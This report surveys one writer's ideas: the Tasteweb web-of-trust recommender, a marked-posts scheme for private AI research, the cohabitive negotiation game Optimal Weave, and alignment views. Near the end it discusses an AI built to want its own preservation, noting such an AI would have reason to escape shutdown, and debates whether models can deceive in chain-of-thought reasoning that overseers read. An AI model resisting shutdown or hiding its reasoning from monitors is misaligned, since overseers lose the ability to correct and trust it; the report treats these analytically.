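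Cutting a link removes everyone who came only through it, which is quick but can remove harmless presences along with bad ones. In the illustration, the advertiser brings in at most 4 presences, counting itself. Dropping Ben removes up to 13, and dropping Ana up to 40. A listener whose friends are slow to act may lose 36 harmless presences to get rid of 4 bad ones. Blocking the advertiser directly avoids this loss, but then every other listener has to do the same. The design works best when endorsers respond to complaints, and the threat of losing their own endorsements gives them a reason to.

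### What readers doubted

A reader who signed as Miguel worried that people who rely on those they trust may form echo chambers, filtering out opinions because they disagree with them, not because the opinions are bad. mako yass had shared the worry for years but had come to think that people in echo chambers "are harmless, look more dangerous than they are". The argument is that they persuade nobody outside and learn too little about the world to get what they want from it. This underestimates the danger, since a group can harass outsiders or capture a small institution without persuading anyone.

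mako yass's other argument is better. People without tools for avoiding each other may leave the platform altogether, or drive their opponents off it. With separate webs, two people who can't stand each other's politics may still meet over music, and listen more respectfully if politics comes up later. A split in a web need not be a defeat either. mako yass thinks it reveals a conflict that was already there, and that the two sides can negotiate once they know they want different things.

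Another commenter asked whether users would have to keep revising their endorsements. mako yass expected this to take little work, because three endorsements per user can reach a very large group. People can also use a web without joining it. For example, someone who wants a good vacuum cleaner can run a query from a central figure among the few people obsessed with vacuum cleaner reviews. Finding that person is harder. mako yass had recently spent an hour looking unsuccessfully for the part of Twitter that discusses trains, and proposed communities of "metacurators" to help people find such groups.

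The same commenter raised sleeper accounts, which behave well until others trust them. mako yass replied about upkeep but did not address this point. Pruning removes a sleeper only after it has done some damage, and a patient sleeper can collect endorsements from honest people whom nobody wants to lose. According to the post, troll farms can be expected to infiltrate even the web meant to exclude them, at least partly and from time to time.

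Viliam predicted that employers and neighbours would put pressure on any account under a person's real name, so people would need an official persona for praising the boss and other personas for everything else. mako yass saw no need to link the personas publicly, but conceded that a new persona usually needs a friend to vouch that it belongs to a human, and that a person's closest friends tend to be visible. Another commenter pointed out that anonymous accounts on Twitter gain followers by posting well, without anyone vouching for them.

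A later comment raised a harder problem. Trust usually implies long acquaintance, so someone with a map of which personas trust each other, and records of who has met whom, could work out the real names of many of them. Nobody answered this at the time. In 2025, mako yass conjectured that negotiators do best when they have complete privacy and can also reveal any facts they choose, and pointed to software that proves the result of a computation without exposing the data behind it. In a web of trust, such a proof might show that a persona has an endorsement from someone within four steps without showing whose. This would be harder to reconcile with Tasteweb's main attraction, that users can see where each recommendation came from.

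Disputes over the meaning of tags are easier to handle. On Reddit, the forum called "trees" is about marijuana. In Tasteweb, marijuana smokers could use the tag as they liked and arborists would never notice, because the people arborists trust would include no smokers. When a web splits like this, an automated process might detect the split and recommend more specific tags for members to vote on. The commenter who brought up the example still doubted that tags could have fixed, clear meanings, and thought the explicit web of trust was the valuable part.

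The same commenter asked what would stop partisans from taking over a tag like "scholarly consensus". mako yass replied that people who tag dishonestly would lose their endorsements and end up in isolated groups, cut off from what is hopefully the largest group. This protects readers who already trust a good scholar, but a newcomer who trusts nobody yet has to choose between rival groups that both claim the tag, and the larger group isn't necessarily the more scholarly one.

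mako yass supplied one objection personally: separating one's output into neat categories is often against one's interests. For many people, the attraction of a large audience is the chance to show it their politics or their products. The answer was tentative. A designer should rely less on users' altruism and more on arrangements that can survive in practice, though trial and error alone may settle on bad ones. Readers do have some leverage, since they can withdraw a music endorsement from someone who fills the music web with politics. But mako yass also described a lazier use, in which people keep one "general good taste" presence and endorse their friends for everything, and admitted that it would work "admirably well" as a recommender. If so, many users may never bother with the separate presences.

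### Marked posts and research secrecy

In 2024 mako yass also applied endorsements to the problem of sharing AI research privately. In *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, Leake (2024) argued that almost any insight about AI may do more to help people build powerful systems than to align them, and that researchers should therefore share such work only privately with trusted colleagues. Leake admitted that no infrastructure for this existed.

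mako yass first replied that there never would be. A community large enough to compete with its adversaries is also large enough to attract spies. If it divides itself into compartments to keep the spies out, it loses the intellectual life it needs to solve the alignment problem. mako yass then had second thoughts ("I should be less resolute about this"), partly because looking for such a design was more or less the job, and proposed a forum feature called marked posts.

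Members in good standing would see the title and abstract of a marked post. To read the rest, they would have to click a button to declare that they were going to, which would leave a receipt visible to the author, the administrators and other members. The system would freeze the access of anyone who opened unusually many posts. Administrators, and members who had read many of the same posts, would then talk to the reader about the material. A reader who clearly understood it would get a higher limit. New members would need an endorsement from an existing one, and the system would raise an alert if someone endorsed too many people too fast, or if the people they had endorsed together did the same.

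One commenter called the scheme fragile, and another noted that a leaker could take screenshots while reading. mako yass claimed only that the limits would stop a few spies from extracting many documents. Suppose the archive holds 500 posts and the limit is five a week. One spy would need 100 weeks to copy everything, and ten spies dividing the work would need ten weeks. The receipts would also help identify leakers. If a forum has 400 members and each post has 40 readers chosen at random, an innocent member has a one in a thousand chance of having read three particular posts that leaked. Real readers share interests, so the list of suspects would be longer, but it would still shrink with every leak.

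Neither measure protects an individual idea. A spy can take it by opening a single post, and after one leak every reader of that post is a suspect. Leake considers even small amounts of help to the builders of powerful systems harmful, and so would not accept occasional leaks.

Someone in the thread offered to build a forum that encrypts each post for chosen readers. mako yass thought this was premature, because everyone mako yass knew who had used encrypted chat on the messaging app Element had lost their keys. A serious system would first need a way to replace stolen keys and recover accounts. By 2026, mako yass expected the big AI laboratories to buy mathematically verified secure software for internal communication as soon as anyone sold it, but added that insiders would still be a risk.

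### What got built

Soon after the original post, mako yass took a reader's suggestion and began a mock-up of Tasteweb in Flutter, a toolkit for building apps. The mock-up scrolled badly. mako yass suspected that it was also re-sorting all the comments for every frame of the animation between pages, but that did not explain the scrolling.

A later, larger project aimed to speed up the databases used for webs of trust. *Tasteweb*, a grant notice from the Dutch foundation NLnet covering June 2023 to January 2026, says the main obstacle to new uses of webs of trust was the speed of existing graph databases, which store networks of links. NLnet does not name the recipient, but the project has the same name and aims as mako yass's. The plan was to add indexes that find shortest paths quickly. If each link's length is the negative logarithm of its strength, the path with the greatest trust in the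 illustration above is also the shortest, so a good shortest-path index would make the morning music query fast. NLnet has since archived the project and states that, "due to circumstances", it did not take place as planned.

By 2026, mako yass saw distribution as the more basic problem. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) had proposed "community notes for everything", which would attach helpful context to misleading content anywhere on the internet. mako yass commented that people had built such annotation tools many times, usually as browser extensions, and that hardly anyone installs those, though a footnote to the comment acknowledged that about 30% of internet users have ad blockers. A feature that is useful only when everyone has it can't spread if each person must first decide they want it.

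The proposed solution is a new kind of web whose apps share data and accept each other's components, so that a new feature can reach everyone at once. mako yass began designing a programming language for it after finding that no existing one was suitable, partly because none could handle two components using the same field name for different things. Better versions of ordinary apps such as blogs, chat and wikis would attract people, and features like annotation would develop from those apps.

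Henry Stanley, who was writing an annotation extension for Chrome, asked whether this was too large an undertaking. mako yass agreed that it was, but answered that WeChat had already done it in China with its mini-apps, and that Facebook, Gmail, Discord and X had all had the chance. Stanley suggested instead recruiting a core group to annotate the top twenty posts on Hacker News, a technology forum. mako yass had no objection to trying it but foresaw a moderation problem. Voting systems like Reddit's need large crowds, which most web pages will never have, so mako yass wanted annotations to appear prominently only to readers whose own web of trust included the annotator. Stanley's plan would produce some evidence early, whereas mako yass's requires a language, a platform and a set of popular apps before anyone can test the web of trust.

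Jonas Hallgren asked whether mako yass was building on the AT Protocol, the open system behind the social network Bluesky. mako yass thought it was poorly designed. It identifies the definitions of data types by internet domain names, so in practice only people who can run a server can publish new types. Addresses derived from the data itself would let anyone do so. mako yass also didn't expect Bluesky users to get much choice of recommendation algorithms, since good ones are expensive to train and users aren't used to paying for them. mako yass praised only one algorithm, "For You", which follows chains of people who like the same posts, but also called it "a bit echo chambery". This suggests that Miguel's worry had regained some force since 2020.

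mako yass's first complaint was that the protocol had no private records, so nobody could build anything on it that people would want to live in. In an early version of the comment, mako yass wondered whether a more enterprising person would write a private extension and wait for the protocol to support private records. mako yass later edited the comment to note that private "spaces" had been added, but kept the other criticisms.

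## Negotiation games and views on AI alignment

When a web of trust splits in Tasteweb, the two sides are supposed to negotiate. mako yass doubts that most people have learned how, because children have little power to bargain with, and adult conflicts are so messy and risky that few people dare to experiment. In September 2023, mako yass proposed teaching the skill with cohabitive games, in which players have partly conflicting goals and are each scored only on their own goals. mako yass had been calling these games peacewagers. The current name comes from *Competitive, Cooperative, and Cohabitive* (Screwtape, 2023), which derived it from "cohabitation".

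### How these games differ from others

Chess is zero-sum, so whatever helps one player hurts the other, and two players who both understand the position have nothing to trade. In a fully cooperative game such as Pandemic, the players all win or all lose, so they have no conflict to settle. One reader of mako yass's post added that such games are really solitaire, since the group does best by letting its strongest player give all the orders.

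Games with temporary alliances come closer. In Settlers of Catan, players trade resources, but only one can win. Another reader imagined a game in which Alice and Bob each have a 20% chance of winning and Carol has 60%. If Alice and Bob agree never to trade with Carol, the chances might become 45%, 45% and 10%. Both benefit from the deal, but the chances still add up to 100%, so everything they gain comes from Carol. With only two players, there would be no deal to make because there would be no third player to take from.

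mako yass blames the rule that the player with the most points wins. Once players care only about their rank, any game becomes zero-sum, even one that would otherwise let everybody do well. Screwtape saw this in a stock-market game with play money. Late in the evening, players who were slightly behind began making trades that would probably lose them money, because losing by a lot was no worse than losing by a little, and a lucky trade might put them first. Real investors have no such reason to gamble.

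Adding second and third places doesn't help much. mako yass told a reader who brought up such games that nobody says how much second place is worth compared with first, and that a game with rankings is still zero-sum overall.

### The prototype

mako yass's prototype, first called Peacewager 1 and later Optimal Weave, takes place on a map of tiles such as forests, fields and lakes. Each player controls two characters. On a turn, each character may move one space and use its special abilities, which change the land or affect other characters. Players also have cards showing what they score for. One may want forests, another fields, and a third volcanoes next to lakes, and most characters lose points for holes. The cards lie face up, so everyone knows what the others want. When the rounds run out, players count their own points, and the rules ask them not to care about anybody else's.

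Players may sign any contract they like. In the 2023 version, anyone who broke one lost their pieces and all their points.

mako yass describes an impasse between San, who likes forests, and Eboshi, who likes fields. Each can turn the other's kind of tile into their own, so they may spend the whole game flipping the same land back and forth. The following numbers are this report's own. Suppose the map has six forests, six fields and two holes. San gets 1 point per forest, Eboshi gets 1 per field, and each hole costs both of them 1, so both stand at 4. Two of the forests and two of the fields lie in disputed ground. A player who leaves it has time to fill one hole, but loses both of their tiles there if the other player stays.

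| | Eboshi fills a hole | Eboshi stays |
|---|---|---|
| **San fills a hole** | San 6, Eboshi 6 | San 3, Eboshi 7 |
| **San stays** | San 7, Eboshi 3 | San 4, Eboshi 4 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Without a contract, each player does better by staying, whatever the other does, and they finish on 4 each. If both sign a promise to leave, a player who stays anyway gets 0 instead of 7, so both keep the promise and finish on 6 each.

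Eboshi might refuse to sign unless San also gives up one of the disputed forests. San would then get 5 points and Eboshi 7. San can call this unfair and offer the even deal again, but if Eboshi still refuses, San should sign, because 5 points is better than the 4 San would get without a contract. If the player with the most points won, San would have to refuse, since 5 to 7 is a defeat and 4 to 4 is a draw. Even the contract that gives them 6 each would be pointless, because it brings neither player any closer to winning.

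mako yass (2024), in *Release*, published an improved version on 17 August with a deck of event cards, which spread the abilities over the first couple of turns and make the end of the game slightly unpredictable. If San and Eboshi had no contract and knew which turn was the last, either could safely cheat on it. Neither would then have a reason to keep faith on the turn before, and so on back to the start. An uncertain ending weakens this reasoning. Contracts should already take care of it, but mako yass found that people want to try playing without them. Turns last one minute, because mako yass thinks that the difficulty of real negotiation lies in doing it under time pressure. The Game Crafter's *optimal weave 0.1* (2024), the shop page for the printed edition, lists the game for two to six players and 30 to 60 minutes.

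A smaller game, Final Autumn Together, addresses the problem that players can't judge from a score alone whether they did well. Players collect supplies for a winter voyage, and a roll of a twenty-sided die then sets its length. Everyone with enough supplies wins. Within the die's range, each extra day of supplies adds five percentage points to the chance of surviving, so a player who wants to survive should act just like one who wants to maximize supplies. mako yass found that the game had too few surprises and went back to Optimal Weave.

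### Playtests

Reports of play are few and informal. In the sessions before the 2023 post, players spent most of their time explaining the game to each other, since they all gained when others understood what they needed. They didn't quite know what to do with unlimited contracts. Nobody tried extortion, though a player could have signed a contract to kill someone's piece unless that person burned their own mountains. mako yass also found it nearly hopeless to stop experienced gamers from assuming, as soon as they saw a score, that the highest score wins.

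In the comments on *Release*, eukaryote, who doesn't normally go for board games, reported having "a lot of fun" and liked that cooperation helped with some combinations of goals and not others. A commenter called the gears to ascension thought four players might be too many for a first game and regretted not using the recommended timer. Another person who tried a printed copy thought the core worked but needed polishing before it would satisfy other players. None of them reported that the game had improved their negotiating, which is its purpose.

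Dweomite, a game developer, complained that the manual left out essential rules, such as when players may make contracts and whether a new deal can cancel an old one. mako yass replied that the manual was for developers, who ought to ask themselves what the rules should be. Dweomite answered that if a designer can't give one example of a good rule, perhaps no good rule exists. The complaint is fair for contracts in particular, because the game depends on them. In the example above, if the penalty for breaking a contract were less than 1 point, San and Eboshi would both cheat.

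### Whether such games already exist

mako yass wrote in 2023 that there really were no other board games like this one. A reader thought this showed ignorance of the field, and named more than a dozen games with cooperation or deal-making in them, including Diplomacy, whose players form alliances and often betray them. mako yass answered that fully cooperative games were beside the point. The alliances in games like Diplomacy do expire and need remaking, but the agreements are vague and take less foresight and invention than writing a good law. Such games may also never teach the skill, since many people already believe that life is zero-sum and these games reinforce the belief.

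This is a good answer about Diplomacy, but other cases are harder to dismiss. Two readers said their groups play Bohnanza, a bean-trading card game, with less concern for who wins, and that generous traders tend to do well. mako yass agreed that some modified Minecraft servers already qualify. After initially looking at only the top six semi-cooperative games on the website BoardGameGeek, mako yass later noticed that it lists 602. Screwtape also counts many online role-playing games.

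Removing the winner from an existing game is not always enough. In Catan, as mako yass pointed out, the longest road and the largest army provide 4 of the 10 points a winner needs, and only one player can hold each. mako yass's claim to be first is therefore too strong, but the narrower claim that very few designers have built a board game specifically for practising negotiation, with open goals and binding deals, still holds.

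### Adding up what people want

mako yass has no research programme on AI alignment. The views below come from scattered comments, most of them a few sentences long. (Jan Kirchner, not mako yass, wrote the LessWrong post *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes*.)

In a comment from no later than mid-May 2024, mako yass gave feedback on an introduction to AI safety that said AI should serve "humane" values and not merely human ones. mako yass accepted that an individual can be inhumane but thought that the aggregate of human values "kind of visibly isn't". mako yass argued that the simplest and most defensible solutions to alignment just aggregate what people want, and that stressing the difference between human and humane values could put people off using those solutions.

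In the mathematical part of the argument, mako yass assumed that people's values are concave, meaning that each additional unit of a good is worth less to a person than the one before. Suppose an AI divides 100 units of wealth between two people, and each person's utility is the square root of their share. Giving everything to one person produces a total utility of 10, while an even split produces about 14.1, so an AI that maximises total utility will split the wealth evenly. Even if the AI counts one person's utility twice as heavily as the other's, the other person still gets 20 units.

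This works for things people want for themselves, but people also want things for and against each other. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* argues that such conflicts of interest make alignment with "humans in general" seem impossible. Once people form factions with shifting loyalties, the game theory is probably too complicated for an AI that has to infer their goals.

An AI can add up people's preferences even when they conflict, but it may not treat everyone decently. In a quick take (a short, informal post), mako yass offered the sum of normalized human preferences as an example of a first approximation to alignment. Normalizing puts everybody on the same scale, for instance from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. Suppose one person in a town of ten follows a religion the other nine dislike. If a ban takes the believer from 1 to 0 and raises each of the others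 by 0.2, the believer loses 1 and the others gain 1.8 in total. The AI therefore bans the religion, even if everyone's taste for wealth is concave, meaning that each extra dollar matters less to them than the last.

mako yass had another reason for optimism, that human cultures reliably become more humane as people reflect more and coordinate better. Perhaps the nine neighbours would come to tolerate the religion. But that is a forecast, and an AI that added up their present preferences would not wait for it to come true. mako yass also suggested defining humane values as any system that reconciles everyone's preferences reasonably well. That makes the values decent by definition, but someone still has to choose the method of balancing.

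Negotiation offers more protection than a sum. San could refuse any deal worth less than 4, and the believer could refuse a ban unless the neighbours offered something better in return. In another comment from the same period, mako yass made this point about gazelles, which can reject a deal that would lead to their extinction because they have better alternatives. This protection depends on what each side can get without a deal. If the neighbours can impose the ban anyway, the believer's refusal achieves nothing. mako yass has admitted to not knowing whether it is "demonic" or legitimate to give agents bargaining power in proportion to their strength or wealth rather than their anthropic measure, and has the same doubt about extortion.

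In another quick take, mako yass wondered whether the earliest superintelligences should be incentivizable instead of aligned, as an easier first target. Developers would build an AI that provably wants something simple, such as its own preservation, and could then offer it survival in exchange for its help. They would not have to specify everyone's values, but an AI that wants above all to survive has a strong reason to escape from anyone able to switch it off.

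### Small leads and late warnings

In the 2024 feedback, mako yass also disputed the idea that slow progress in AI would give people "warning shots" and a chance to fight back. yass replied that exponential growth is usually not slow, and that even slow growth guarantees neither, because "a small sustained advantage" is enough to win a war outright.

Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat, shows how this could happen. In the model, each side loses fighters at a rate proportional to the other side's size. If equally skilled forces of 110 and 100 fight to the finish, the larger side's 10% lead is enough for it to wipe out the smaller one and have √(110² − 100²), or about 46, survivors. mako yass acknowledged that countries now seldom carry wars that far, but took the twentieth century as proof that they can.

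This is a good reason not to rely on warning shots, though it doesn't show that none will come. People could still use an early warning to stop an AI from gaining the lead.

By 2026 mako yass was also expressing some optimism about alignment, calling it solvable and "fairly likely to be solved" in reply to someone who expected humanity to lose out in Darwinian competition. In the same comments, mako yass dismissed as hopeless the idea that people could keep pace with machines by editing their genes. mako yass had earlier expressed similar doubts about brain implants, comparing them to exoskeletons for horses that have to compete with cars.

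mako yass still thought in 2026 that winning depends mostly on moving first. An agent that gives up things it values to become a better fighter therefore loses them for little gain. The comments also predict that information technology will make coordination trivially easy, and that the powerful agents of the future will coordinate while each tries to keep control of its own part of the universe. These two predictions are hard to combine. Eboshi has to bargain because San can hold the disputed ground, and an AI with a decisive lead might face no one who could.

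### Written reasoning

In a separate comment, also written by mid-May 2024, mako yass praised chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, as a space where the model will "earnestly confess its inner thoughts and plans". mako yass argued that training puts no pressure on that text, so the model mostly can't learn to deceive in it. The premise is doubtful, because developers who reward a model for good answers also reinforce the reasoning that came before them, candid or not. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, concluded that written reasoning can be misleading and is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model.
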